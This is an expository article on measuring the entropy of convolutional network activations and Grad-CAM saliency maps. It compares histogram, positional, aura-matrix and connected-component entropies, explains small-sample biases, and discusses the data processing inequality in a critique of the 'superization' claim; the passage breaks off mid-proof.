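# Entropy of hidden-layer activations in convolutional networks: what it shows about representation and the concentration of information

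## What does it mean to measure the entropy of a convolutional layer?

A convolutional neural network is a computer model, used mostly on images, that passes its input through a series of layers to produce a score for each possible answer, such as "cat" or "dog". Each hidden layer, between the input and the final scores, turns the image into a stack of two-dimensional grids of numbers. A single layer can produce hundreds of grids for one photograph, too many to read by eye. Some researchers therefore summarize each grid by its entropy, a single number that measures how varied or unpredictable the grid's values are, and track how it changes from layer to layer.

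A drop in entropy with depth may seem to show that the network is gathering scattered detail into fewer, more abstract features. Muşat and Andonie (2021) draw this conclusion most openly in *Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning*. They borrow the word "superization" from semiotics, the study of signs, where it means merging signs into higher-level signs (letters into words, say), and they hold that superization concentrates information by lowering entropy. Judging that claim requires knowing how the grids are produced and which quantity's entropy is being measured.

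### From an image to a stack of activation maps

A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input. CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, the notes for a Stanford course, describe a typical filter as five pixels wide, five high and three deep, with one slice each for the red, green and blue of a colour image, which makes 75 weights. At every position, the layer multiplies the weights by the 75 input values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and records the sum. The grid of sums is the filter's activation map, also called a feature map. A high value marks a place where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Training sets the weights, and filters in the first layer usually come to respond to edges or blotches of colour.

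Each filter produces its own activation map, so a layer's output is a block with a width, a height and one channel per filter. Each filter in the next layer takes input from all of these channels at once. From here on, "unit" means one filter together with the activation maps it produces.

Most networks then apply ReLU, the function max(0, x), which replaces negative values with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting maps often contain many exact zeros.

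Stride and pooling also change the size of the maps. The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between positions. For an input of width W, a filter of width F, a border of P added zeros on each side and a stride S, the output has width (W − F + 2P)/S + 1. A 5×5 filter moving one pixel at a time over a 32×32 image with no border gives a 28×28 map. Pooling shrinks each map by a fixed rule. In the lecture slides *CS 4644-DL / 7643-A*, Xu works through an example with a 4×4 map. Its 2×2 blocks hold 1, 1, 5 and 6 (top left); 2, 4, 7 and 8 (top right); 1, 2, 2 and 3 (bottom left); and 0, 1, 3 and 4 (bottom right).

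Max pooling takes the largest value in each 2×2 block, which gives 6, 8, 3 and 4. Average pooling takes the mean of each block, which gives 3.25, 5.25, 2 and 2. Both outputs have a quarter as many values as the input. Pooling has no weights, so it works the same way in a trained network as in one with random weights. Pooling and convolution with a stride above one are both commonly called downsampling.

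In deeper layers, each value depends on a larger patch of the original image, called its receptive field. With 3×3 filters and a stride of one, a value in the first layer depends on a 3×3 patch, a value in the second on a 5×5 patch and a value in the third on a 7×7 patch. Downsampling makes the patch grow faster. This growth underlies the idea that deep layers respond to whole objects and shallow ones to edges, because a unit that covers only nine pixels cannot respond to a wheel.

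AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, shows the usual overall shape. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech list its sizes, from which the last column here follows by multiplication:

| Stage | Width × height | Channels | Values in one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 227×227 | 3 | 51,529 |
| First convolution | 55×55 | 96 | 3,025 |
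| First pooling | 27×27 | 96 | 729 |
| Second convolution | 27×27 | 256 | 729 |
| Second pooling | 13×13 | 256 | 169 |
| Third and fourth convolutions | 13×13 | 384 | 169 |
| Fifth convolution | 13×13 | 256 | 169 |
| Third pooling | 6×6 | 256 | 36 |

In deeper layers, the maps generally get smaller and the channels increase in number, though not at every step (AlexNet drops from 384 channels back to 256). AlexNet's first maps hold 3,025 numbers each and its last hold 36, so an entropy comparison between an early map and a late one involves objects of very different size.

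### Entropy

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of information. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

and the unit is the bit. Take a coin. If heads and tails are equally likely, the entropy is exactly 1 bit. If heads comes up nine times in ten, it drops to about 0.47 bits, since most tosses now bring no surprise, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. With n possible outcomes the entropy can never exceed log₂ n, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely.

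Picking one of the sixteen values in Xu's small map at random gives an outcome with an entropy of about 2.95 bits. The entropy is 2 bits after max pooling and 1.5 bits after average pooling. It falls without any learning because pooling leaves only four values, and a random pick from four values cannot have an entropy above 2 bits.

With two variables there are more quantities to define. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels can each be on or off, that both are on 40% of the time, both off 40% of the time, and that each of the two mixed cases has a probability of 10%. Taken alone, each pixel has an entropy of 1 bit. The joint entropy H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair, with four outcomes, and comes to about 1.72 bits. The conditional entropy is what remains uncertain about one pixel when the other is known:

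$$H(Y|X) = H(X,Y) - H(X) \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information is the uncertainty that the neighbour has removed:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent. The terminology in this literature is not always consistent. Shen and Shen (2020), in *An Information-theoretic Visual Analysis Framework for Convolutional Neural Networks*, compute the mutual information between the channels of two layers, H(X) − H(X|Y), but call it "channel capacity". Capacity in Shannon's sense is the highest mutual information that a communication channel allows under any input distribution.

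### Which probability distribution?

An activation map is a grid of numbers with no built-in probabilities, so anyone measuring its entropy must first decide what counts as an outcome and how to assign probabilities. Researchers make these choices differently but all call the result "entropy".

| The probabilities run over | Name | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Values in one map | Histogram entropy | How varied are the activation strengths, wherever they lie? |
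| Positions in one map | Position entropy | Over how many places does the map's total activation spread? |
| Pairs of adjacent pixels | Aura matrix entropy | How much does a pixel's neighbour leave unknown about it? |
| Images of one class | Feature entropy | Does a unit's map keep a similar layout from one image to the next? |
| On and off states of a neuron | Neuron-state entropy | How evenly do inputs divide between those that switch the neuron on and those that leave it off? |
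| Directions in activation space | Spectral entropy | Along how many independent directions do a layer's outputs vary? |

The activation space in the last row has one axis for each number the layer outputs, so each image is a single point in it.

These six entropies measure different properties. For example, a 4×4 map with its left half fully on and its right half off has the same histogram entropy, 1 bit, as a map with eight fully lit pixels scattered at random. Their position entropy is also the same, 3 bits, because it depends on how many positions share the activation and not on whether those positions touch. Of these measures, only an entropy of neighbouring pairs, which is a type of spatial entropy, can distinguish the two maps. All three are calculated from a single map of a single image, so none of them measures whether the unit responds differently to cats and lorries.

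Shen and Shen preserve part of this distinction by defining two entropies. They compute the "intra-sample" entropy from a histogram, rescaling a map's values to between −1 and 1, sorting them into bins (32, for example) and taking the entropy of the bin counts. The number of bins affects the result, since the maximum is 5 bits with 32 bins and 8 bits with 256. They compute the "inter-sample" entropy over many images by converting the distances between pairs of samples into probabilities, so each outcome is a pair.

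On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in ten classes, Shen and Shen found an inter-sample entropy of about 19.9 bits for a dataset with 100 images per class and 25.2 bits for one with 2,000 per class. They interpreted the rise as greater diversity, and the network did train faster on the larger set. But the outcomes in this measure are pairs, and a larger dataset contains many more of them. This raises the maximum possible entropy even if the new images are no more varied than the old, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the rise reflects greater diversity.

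### Saliency maps are a further step away

Muşat and Andonie measure the entropy of saliency maps, not activation maps. A saliency map is a heatmap of how much each position contributes to the score of a chosen class. They compute these maps with a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) devised in *Grad-CAM* to explain a network's individual decisions.

Grad-CAM starts from a class c and the network's score for it, yᶜ, taken before the final step that converts scores into probabilities. For every value in every activation map Aᵏ of a layer, it computes the gradient, that is, how much the score would change with a small change in that value. Averaging the gradients over all Z positions of a map gives one weight per channel:

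$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The saliency map is the weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The ReLU keeps only the positions that raise the score. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without it, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class and located objects less well.

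The entropy of L can differ from the entropy of the maps used to compute it for several reasons, most obviously because L depends on the chosen class. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the method produces one heatmap over the cat and another over the dog, both from the same activations. A layer has one set of activations per image but as many saliency maps as there are classes, and the entropies of those maps can differ.

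The sum over channels matters just as much. Suppose a layer has 36 maps of 6×6, each with a single bright spot in a different place. Each map has a position entropy of zero, but adding them with equal positive weights gives a perfectly even heatmap, which has the highest position entropy possible for 36 places, about 5.2 bits. Two identical maps with equal and opposite weights cancel to give a blank heatmap, however intricate the maps are.

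The weights also depend on every layer between the chosen one and the output, so the saliency map of an early layer partly reflects what later layers do. Before computing entropy, Muşat and Andonie rescale each heatmap so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 255. Two heatmaps with the same pattern then have the same entropy, even if one was a hundred times stronger before rescaling.

A more practical worry is that Grad-CAM heatmaps are less reliable as explanations of a class in early layers. Selvaraju and colleagues aimed Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layers, where they expected the best balance between meaning and spatial detail. When they applied it to shallower layers of ResNets, a family of very deep networks, it became significantly worse at telling classes apart. Muşat and Andonie apply it to every layer, so any curve of saliency entropy against depth begins with the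 least reliable heatmaps.

### What "concentrated" can mean

The phrase "information is concentrated" covers at least three claims.

Lower entropy can mean that a layer has fewer distinct states. Merging two outcomes into one never raises entropy, and Muşat and Andonie build on this fact. In their example, a reader treats every form of the letter "a", handwritten or capital, as the same sign. Merging "a" with "o" would also lower the entropy, but the reader could then no longer tell "cat" from "cot".

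A drop in entropy from one layer to the next can mean that activation is concentrated in fewer places. In a photo of a dog, for example, a heatmap that covered half the image might shrink to a spot on the dog's face. This is the change people notice when they compare saliency maps from successive layers.

Or it can mean that task information has become easier to read out, so that a simple rule applied to the layer's output recovers the class of the image. Checking this requires many images and their labels, so the entropy of a single map is not enough.

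The variety of a unit's states, the spatial spread of its activation and the information it carries about the class need not go together. A faulty unit that activates the same corner of its map for every image has few states and a single active place, and its output carries no information about the class. A unit that fills its entire map when the picture contains grass, and stays at zero otherwise, has activation spread as widely as possible, but its output shows whether there is grass. Low entropy is ambiguous even at the network's output. Muşat and Andonie describe successful recognition as ending with an output entropy of zero, but Shen and Shen, writing about the entropy of a classifier's predictions, point out that a network that wrongly puts every image into one class also has low entropy.

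Entropy can show that a layer has fewer states or fewer active positions, but these describe only the shape of its activation maps. They would be evidence about what the network represents only if class information also became easier to read out, and if they differed between the trained network and an untrained control with the same architecture and random weights. The control is needed because it downsamples its maps in the same way but has learned nothing.

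## How is spatial entropy calculated, and what else changes the number?

Each entropy of a single map applies Shannon's formula to the probabilities of brightness levels, positions, pairs of neighbouring pixels or connected patches. *SpatEntropy* (2018), which describes an R package, sorts the spatial versions into two families. The first goes back to work by Batty in 1974 and measures how an event spreads over an area. Position entropy is close to this family. The second, which includes aura matrix entropy, goes back to O'Neill and colleagues in 1988 and counts which values occur side by side.

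### Levels and positions

Histogram entropy is calculated for one map of one image by sorting the map's rescaled values into bins. Shen and Shen average it over all input images to get one number per channel. Channels can have the same average but vary differently across images. For example, a channel at 0 bits for half of the images and 4 bits for the other half has the same average as one that stays at 2 bits.

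Position entropy needs no bins. Divide each value a_i by the map's total, and treat the result as the probability of position i:

$$p_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad H_{pos} = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The values must not be negative, so the formula does not work on a map taken before ReLU.

Spatial entropy depends on resolution because its maximum is log₂ N for N positions. For example, a 28×28 map whose right half is fully lit has 392 lit positions and a spatial entropy of 8.61 bits. Max pooling with 2×2 blocks turns it into a 14×14 map with the same pattern but only 98 lit positions, which lowers the entropy by exactly 2 bits, to 6.61.

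Batty's version avoids this. It divides the probability of each zone by the zone's area, as Peruzzo, Sangineto and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Entropy as an Inductive Bias for Vision Transformers*, point out. If each position's area is its share of the whole image, both half-lit maps come out at −1 bit. (Entropies of densities can be negative.)

### Pairs of neighbouring pixels

To take account of arrangement, the outcomes have to be pairs. For a displacement of k rows and l columns, let p_gg′(k,l) be the share of pixel pairs in which one pixel has the value g and the pixel at that displacement has the value g′. The entropy of the pair is

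$$H(k,l) = -\sum_g\sum_{g'} p_{gg'}(k,l)\,\log_2 p_{gg'}(k,l)$$

Using one table of probabilities for the entire map assumes that neighbours are related in the same way everywhere, which the literature calls homogeneity. Muşat and Andonie, who use 256 grey levels, then apply a standardized measure that they take from Journel and Deutsch (1993), in *Entropy and spatial disorder*:

$$H_R(k,l) = \frac{H(k,l) - H(0)}{H(0)}$$

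H(0) is the entropy of one pixel alone, which is the histogram entropy with one bin per grey level. The entropy of a pair minus the entropy of one member is the conditional entropy of the other, so

$$H_R(k,l) = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(X)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(Y|X)}{H(X)}$$

H_R is the share of a pixel's uncertainty that remains once its neighbour is known. The two neighbouring pixels in the previous section, with a joint entropy of 1.72 bits and 1 bit each, have an H_R of 0.72. A value of 0 means that the neighbour's value determines the pixel's, and 1 means that the two are independent. The remainder, 1 − H_R, is the mutual information between the pixels divided by the entropy of one pixel. Li and Deutsch, in *Mutual Information and Its Application In Spatial Statistics*, likewise propose mutual information as a summary of the correlation between two locations.

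Spatial disorder entropy, also from Journel and Deutsch, averages H_R over all pairs of positions in an m×n map:

$$H_{SDE} \approx \frac{1}{(mn)^2}\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k,l} H_R(i-k,\,j-l)$$

Muşat and Andonie print the factor as 1/mn, but the sum has (mn)² terms, so the factor must be 1/(mn)² to keep the result near or below 1. They rejected this measure because it is slow to compute and barely varies. Most pairs of positions in an image are far apart and almost independent, so the result is close to 1 for nearly every image.

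They use aura matrix entropy instead, which averages H_R over the set D of displacements to the four nearest neighbours:

$$H_{AME} \approx \frac{1}{4}\sum_{(k,l)\in D} H_R(k,l), \qquad D = \{(0,\pm 1),\ (\pm 1,0)\}$$

They credit it to Volden, Giraudon and Berthod (1995), who measured redundancy in satellite images in *Modelling image redundancy*. The word "aura" comes from texture research, where *Markov/Gibbs Texture Modeling* used it for a framework that connects random-field models to co-occurrence matrices, which record how often each pair of grey levels appears side by side. Left and right displacements produce the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, as do up and down, so the four terms reduce to two, one horizontal and one vertical.

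### Four small maps

In a 4×4 map with zeros in its left half and ones in its right half, every row contains three horizontal pairs: (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Each kind makes up a third of the horizontal pairs, so their joint entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Subtracting the 1-bit entropy of a single pixel gives a horizontal H_R of 0.585. Half of the vertical pairs are (0,0) and half are (1,1), so their joint entropy is 1 bit and the vertical H_R is 0. The aura matrix entropy is the average of the two H_R values, about 0.29.

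On a checkerboard, half of the pairs in either direction are (0,1) and half are (1,0). The joint entropy is 1 bit, and the aura matrix entropy is 0. The checkerboard scores lower than the map with a single solid region because a pixel's neighbour determines its value everywhere, while the solid region has an edge where the value is uncertain. Aura matrix entropy is low when a pixel's value is predictable from its neighbour's, which can happen whether or not the activation is concentrated in one place.

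| 4×4 map | Histogram entropy | Position entropy | Aura matrix entropy | Connected-component entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right half lit | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0.29 | 0 bits |
| Checkerboard | 1 bit | 3 bits | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2×2 block lit in the centre | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 1.21 | 0 bits |
| Four corners lit | 0.81 bits | 2 bits | 0.54 | 2 bits |

In the third row, the central block scores 1.21, more than twice the score of four separate corners, although Muşat and Andonie give the range of H_R as 0 to 1. This happens because a pixel inside the map belongs to two horizontal pairs and a pixel on the left or right edge belongs to only one. The pairs therefore give extra weight to the interior, where the block is, while H(0) counts every pixel once. The identity with conditional entropy is exact only when the two counts agree, which they nearly do on large maps. On a 55×55 map with the lit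 pixels well inside it, a 2×2 block scores 0.66, lower than the 1.03 for four scattered pixels, as expected.

The measure can also be negative. A 4×4 ramp whose columns have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a pixel entropy of 2 bits but only three kinds of horizontal pair, so its horizontal H_R is −0.21.

The definition is also ambiguous. Muşat and Andonie's formula averages the entropies of the two directions, while their text describes averaging the probabilities first to obtain one table for the image. On the half-lit map, a pooled table gives 0.48 instead of 0.29, or 0.65 if every pair is also counted in reverse. Pooling never gives a lower result, because the entropy of two averaged distributions is at least the average of their entropies. Both versions discard direction, so a map of horizontal stripes and a map of vertical stripes can have the same aura matrix entropy. Razlighi and Kehtarnavaz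 (2014), in *Spatial Mutual Information as Similarity Measure for 3-D Brain Image Registration*, note that treating all neighbours alike makes a similarity measure less sensitive to changes along particular directions.

### Connected patches

Peruzzo and colleagues designed their entropy to favour a few solid regions. They devised it as a training penalty for vision transformers, a type of image model that relies on attention where a convolutional network relies on filters, but the calculation works on any grid of numbers:

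1. Subtract the map's mean from every value and set negative results to zero.
2. Group the remaining positions into connected components, counting two positions as connected if they touch along a side or at a corner.
3. Add up the values in each component and divide by the total, which gives a probability P(C_j).
4. Compute −Σ P(C_j) log P(C_j).

The entropy is zero for a single component of any size and 3 bits for eight components of equal weight. It is therefore lower for the central block in the table than for the four corners, as it should be.

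It fails on the checkerboard. The lit squares touch at their corners, so all eight form one component and the entropy is 0. If only shared sides counted, the entropy would be 3 bits. Random noise causes the same problem. Cutting uniform noise at its mean leaves about half of the positions lit. On a large grid where corners count, scattered positions begin to join into one giant component once about 41% are lit, so most of the lit positions in the noise form a single region and the entropy is low.

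### Why small maps score low

Maps in deep layers are usually much smaller than those in early ones, and aura matrix entropy depends strongly on map size. Uniform random noise shows this best because its true entropy is known. If each pixel independently takes one of 256 grey levels, a single pixel has 8 bits of entropy, a pair has 16, and H_R should be 1 at any size.

There are 256², or 65,536, possible pairs of grey levels, but a 55×55 map contains only 55 × 54 = 2,970 horizontal pairs. The entropy calculated from their counts therefore cannot exceed log₂ 2,970, or 11.54 bits, even if every pair is different. A few pairs coincide by chance, which lowers the entropy to 11.49 bits. The 3,025 single pixels fill their 256 bins quite well and give 7.94 bits. H_R is then (11.49 − 7.94)/7.94, or about 0.45, less than half the correct value.

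The table below shows the expected values for the other map sizes in AlexNet, calculated the same way. The last column uses 16 grey levels, which allow only 256 possible pairs.

| Map of random noise | Horizontal pairs | Pixel entropy, 256 levels | Pair entropy, 256 levels | H_R, 256 levels | H_R, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55×55 | 2,970 | 7.94 bits | 11.49 bits | 0.45 | 0.99 |
| 27×27 | 702 | 7.72 bits | 9.44 bits | 0.22 | 0.93 |
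| 13×13 | 156 | 6.82 bits | 7.28 bits | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| 6×6 | 30 | 5.04 bits | 4.91 bits | −0.03 | 0.31 |
| Correct value | | 8 bits | 16 bits | 1 | 1 |

Spatial entropy therefore falls steeply from the first stage of AlexNet to the last even for pure noise, which does not become more ordered. At 13×13, the measure can fail to distinguish between arrangements at all. If all 169 pixels have different values, every pair is unique and H_R is −0.02, whether the pixels form a smooth gradient or are scattered at random.

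Image-processing researchers have long known about this problem. Volden and colleagues mention "insufficient statistics for small images" and introduced a distance between grey levels to deal with it. Razlighi and Kehtarnavaz describe the same difficulty in aligning brain scans, where one method needs a joint histogram of four values but a typical scan has too few points to fill it. Rueckert and colleagues, who devised that method, cut the number of grey levels to 16, which made the method somewhat less effective.

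*Information Bottleneck in Deep Learning* (Muşat and Andonie, 2022) extends aura matrix entropy to pairs of saliency maps, which makes the shortage of examples extreme. Each outcome is now a combination of four pixel values, two from each map. With 256 levels per pixel, there are about 4.3 billion possible combinations, but a pair of 55×55 maps supplies only 2,970 examples in each direction. Unless the maps contain large flat areas, almost every example will be unique, so the joint entropy will depend mainly on the number of pixels.

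Enlarging every map to the size of the input image supplies more pairs but doesn't solve this problem, because the new pixels are copies or blends of the old ones. For example, a random black-and-white map of 13×13 pixels has an H_R of about 0.99. Replacing every pixel with a 17×17 block of the same colour lowers H_R to 0.18, because most neighbours now lie in the same block.

With 256 levels and smooth interpolation, adjacent pixels typically differ by about five grey levels after 13×13 noise is enlarged 17-fold. This leaves roughly 4 bits of uncertainty out of nearly 8, so H_R is around 0.5, well above the 0.07 of the original small map but well below the 0.87 of noise generated at the enlarged size. Each further doubling of the enlargement halves the difference between neighbours and removes about one more bit. Deeper maps need more enlargement, so the H_R of noise falls with depth under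 this method too.

Muşat and Andonie do not say whether they resized their maps, only that they modified a public implementation of Grad-CAM. Their values are therefore hard to reproduce or to compare with a noise baseline.

### Bins, zeros and borders

Whether histogram entropy appears to fall with depth can depend on the number of bins. With 256 bins, the entropy of uniform noise falls from 7.9 bits on a 55×55 map to 5.0 on a 6×6 map. With 32 bins, it falls only from 5.0 to 4.3. A 6×6 map has 36 values, so its entropy cannot exceed 5.17 bits with any number of bins. Adding bins therefore raises the entropy much more for early layers than for late ones.

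Rescaling by the minimum and maximum makes every bin depend on the two most extreme values in the map. Suppose 35 of the values in a 6×6 map are evenly spread between 0 and 1. With 32 bins, those 35 values alone have an entropy of about 5 bits. If the remaining value is 100, all 35 fall into the lowest bin and the entropy of the map is 0.18 bits. Rescaling also stretches the faint variations of an almost flat map over the full range. A completely flat map has no range to rescale, so its H_R is zero divided by zero. Whoever writes the code has to pick a value for such maps or leave them out, and the choice affects the layer average if many units are inactive.

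ReLU makes many values exactly zero, which lowers histogram entropy. If a map's values spread evenly over 32 bins and half of them become zero, the entropy falls from 5 bits to about 3.5. If 90% become zero, the entropy falls below 1 bit.

Aura matrix entropy can rise when pixel entropy falls. The 27×27 noise map with 256 levels has an H_R of 0.22. Setting a random half of its pixels to zero lowers the pixel entropy from 7.7 to 4.7 bits. The pair entropy drops proportionally less, from 9.4 to 7.3 bits, so H_R rises to about 0.55. By this measure the map is more disordered, although no learning was involved. In a trained network the zeros often form large patches, which make neighbours more alike, so whether H_R rises or falls depends on where the zeros are.

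Zero padding also affects entropy because it creates a pattern at the borders of the map. If a 3×3 averaging filter is applied to a uniform image of brightness 1 with a border of zeros, the output is 1 in the interior, 2/3 along the edges and 4/9 in the corners. The histogram entropy is 0.38 bits for a 55×55 output and 0.98 bits for a 13×13 output, even though the image is uniform. The outermost ring makes up 7% of a 55×55 map, 28% of a 13×13 map and 56% of a 6×6 map, so border effects grow with depth as the maps shrink.

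To calculate one entropy for a layer with hundreds of channels, researchers also have to choose how to combine the channels. They can average the entropies of the maps, pool all the maps' values into one histogram, or add up the maps and take the entropy of the sum, as in Grad-CAM entropy. Suppose one map is half zeros and half ones, and another of the same size is half twos and half threes. With one bin per value, each map has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average is also 1 bit. The pooled histogram has four equally common values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Researchers can compare the entropies of two layers only if they combine the channels in the same way for both.

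The input image also affects the entropy. A photograph of a beaver in reeds starts with more variation than one of an aeroplane against a clear sky, and some of that difference carries through the layers. Resolution alone can also change a picture's entropy. Muşat and Andonie give the example of a newspaper photograph. Under magnification, it consists of black and white patches and its entropy is low. At reading distance, many shades of grey appear and the entropy rises. From far away, the picture blurs into a uniform grey and the entropy approaches zero. How quickly it falls depends on how much structure the picture contains. A network that repeatedly downsamples its maps may produce a similar decline, so it is useful to also shrink the input photograph to each layer's size, without any network, and measure its entropy.

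### Comparisons between definitions

Muşat and Andonie's choice follows a recommendation in *A comparison study of image spatial entropy* (Razlighi and Kehtarnavaz, 2009). Razlighi and Kehtarnavaz tested the existing definitions on synthetic images with identical histograms but different arrangements, so any difference in the result had to come from the arrangement. They found that the aura matrix version was the most effective but still had deficiencies. Muşat and Andonie mention that it overestimates the information in an image.

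Gao, Li and Zhang (2018) later ran a broader test in *Thermodynamics-Based Evaluation of Various Improved Shannon Entropies for Configurational Information*. They gradually disordered a natural image of 150×215 pixels, imitating the mixing of two gases. In each of 20,000 rounds, they picked half of the pixels at random and swapped each with a random neighbour. The histogram never changed, so ordinary entropy stayed constant. They then checked whether 23 spatial variants rose along the logarithmic curve expected for mixing gases. All but two did. Both exceptions used local binary patterns, which record which of a pixel's neighbours are brighter than it.

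The 23 measures did not include aura matrix entropy in Muşat and Andonie's form, but they did include the entropy H(k,l) of adjacent pairs. Since H(0) is fixed when the histogram is fixed, H_R rises and falls with H(k,l), so the findings for H(k,l) also apply to H_R. Pair entropies tracked the mixing, though less smoothly than several other measures, and combining directions made them steadier. Their main weakness was levelling off early. On a scale where 1 means an immediate jump to the maximum, most variants scored between 0.96 and 0.98, while the best measure, a distance-based one by Claramunt, scored 0.82.

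Gao and colleagues attribute this to the distance over which each measure is sensitive. When they moved one pixel to a different part of a small image while keeping its immediate surroundings the same, only Claramunt's measure and one based on several image scales changed. A pair entropy responds to fine texture, and two maps with the same texture can differ in whether their bright regions are close together or at opposite ends. Claramunt's measure compares the average distance between pixels of equal value with that between pixels of different values. It is slow to compute, and Gao and colleagues question whether it counts as an entropy, since removing its probabilities barely changes the curve.

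The test image had 32,250 pixels, over ten times as many as AlexNet's largest map and almost 200 times as many as a 13×13 map. A definition that ranks well at that size may still fail on the smaller maps of a deep layer.

An alternative by Razlighi, Kehtarnavaz and Nosratinia (2009), in *Computation of Image Spatial Entropy Using Quadrilateral Markov Random Field*, builds the entropy of a whole image from joint histograms of two pixels at a time. Per pixel, it comes to

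$$H(X,X_u) + H(X,X_l) - H(X) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(X_u,X_l) + H(X_u,X_r)\right]$$

where u, l and r mark the neighbours above, to the left and to the right. For random noise with 256 levels, the correct result is 16 + 16 − 8 − 16 = 8 bits. With the pairs available in a 13×13 map, it comes out at about 0.6. The formula takes diagonal relations into account, but every term still needs enough pairs.

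### Available corrections

The simplest correction is to shuffle the pixels of each map many times, recompute the spatial entropy each time, and compare the average with the original. Shuffling preserves the histogram, the zeros and the size, so any difference reflects arrangement. For the half-lit 4×4 map, shuffled versions average about 0.8, far above the original's 0.29. The method works only if shuffled maps have clearly higher entropy than ordered ones. At 13×13 with 256 levels, shuffled noise has an entropy of only 0.07, and hardly any arrangement could be distinguished from it. Using 16 levels restores most of the entropy range but merges small differences in activation.

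The gap between the original and shuffled entropies also depends on the number of pairs, so shuffling alone does not make layers of different sizes comparable. Cutting 13×13 windows out of a 55×55 map and averaging their entropies matches the sizes and leaves the relation between neighbours intact. Shrinking the large map by averaging would also match the sizes, but it removes fine texture and so changes what is being compared.

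Bias-corrected estimators adjust for the outcomes that a small sample misses. The best known, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits to an entropy calculated from N observations that fall into K different bins. It works well when N is much larger than K. On the 55×55 noise map, it raises the pixel entropy from 7.94 to almost exactly 8 bits. The 13×13 map gives only 156 pairs for 65,536 possible bins, which is too few for any correction of this kind to make up for. There it raises the pair entropy from 7.3 to 8.0 bits, when the correct figure is 16, and H_R from 0.07 to 0.09.

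Combining pairs from many images into one table gives a far better estimate of spatial entropy, especially with fewer grey levels. A thousand images provide 156,000 horizontal pairs for each unit in a 13×13 layer. Every image must use the same grey scale, so the maps can't be rescaled separately. The result describes the unit's typical texture over the whole set of images and doesn't give a separate value for each one.

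## Does lower entropy mean that a layer has gathered or discarded information?

Unlike the entropy of a single map, the entropy of a layer's complete output over many images cannot rise from one layer to the next, provided that every activation can take only finitely many values. Here, the layer's output for one image, all its maps together, counts as a single outcome T. Each bit by which the entropy H(T) falls is a bit of information about the input that the network has discarded.

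### Why entropy over inputs cannot rise

In a deterministic network, one layer's output T₁ fixes the next layer's output T₂, so the pair has the same entropy as T₁ alone. Splitting that joint entropy the other way gives

$$H(T_1) = H(T_1,T_2) = H(T_2) + H(T_1|T_2)$$

and therefore

$$H(T_1) - H(T_2) = H(T_1|T_2) \ge 0$$

Khadivi, Tandon and Ramakrishnan (2016), in *Flow of Information in Feed-Forward Deep Neural Networks*, reach the same result by grouping the earlier layer's outputs that lead to the same later output. The fall in entropy equals the average entropy within these groups. They also point out that the image X determines T, so I(X;T) equals H(T).

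If a layer gives a different output for each of four equally likely images, two of cats and two of dogs, the entropy of its output is 2 bits. If the next layer gives both cats the same output, the entropy falls to 1.5 bits, and the output still identifies the animal in every image. If the next layer instead gives one cat and one dog the same output, the entropy also falls to 1.5 bits, but the output no longer identifies the animal in those two images, and its information about the animal falls from 1 bit to 0.5 bits.

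A layer "gathers" the cats by discarding the difference between them while keeping the label. Khadivi and colleagues show that a network can lose at most H(X|Y) bits, the uncertainty about the image once its label Y is known, before it starts to lose the label. In the example the limit is 1 bit, and a layer with one output for cats and another for dogs reaches it.

The general form of this rule is the data processing inequality, which also covers networks with random noise. If T₂ depends on X only through T₁, then

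$$I(X;T_1) = I(X;T_2) + I(X;T_1|T_2) \ge I(X;T_2)$$

The equality comes from expanding I(X;T₁,T₂) in both orders and dropping the term I(X;T₂|T₁), which is zero because T₂ provides no further information about X once T₁ is known. The same argument with the label Y in place of the image X gives I(T₁;Y) ≥ I(T₂;Y).

The inequality holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so a fall in this entropy with depth is not evidence of learning. A deep layer also cannot contain more information about the class than a shallow one, but it can make that information easier to read out. The inequality requires each layer to be computed only from the layer before it. In a ResNet, a shortcut adds each block's input to its output, so the inequality holds from block to block but can fail for a layer inside a block.

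Because the inequality is a theorem, any estimate that violates it must be wrong, so it provides a test of methods for estimating information. Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, estimated the information between the input and each layer of small convolutional networks on four image datasets. The estimates mostly fell with depth, as the inequality requires. Yu and colleagues also made estimates for the error signals that run backwards through the network during training, and a few of these violated the inequality. They suspect that the setting of their estimator caused the violations.

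### The superization theorem

Muşat and Andonie's theorem that superization lowers entropy comes from Helmar Frank, who applied information theory to teaching in the 1960s. Frank distinguished two types of superization. Type I forms classes, such as all the shapes of the letter "a", and type II forms compounds, such as words. Muşat and Andonie treat pooling as type I and convolution as type II, and prove the theorem separately for each.

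The proof for type I is that merging two signs never raises entropy, as with the two cats. Pooling is such a merge. Four on/off pixels have 16 possible patterns, and max pooling turns 15 of them into "on" and the other into "off". The entropy of the pooled value over many images therefore cannot exceed the entropy of the whole block, but it can exceed the entropy of any one pixel in the block without contradicting the theorem.

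The proof for type II rests on a different inequality:

$$H(X) + H(Y) \ge H(X,Y)$$

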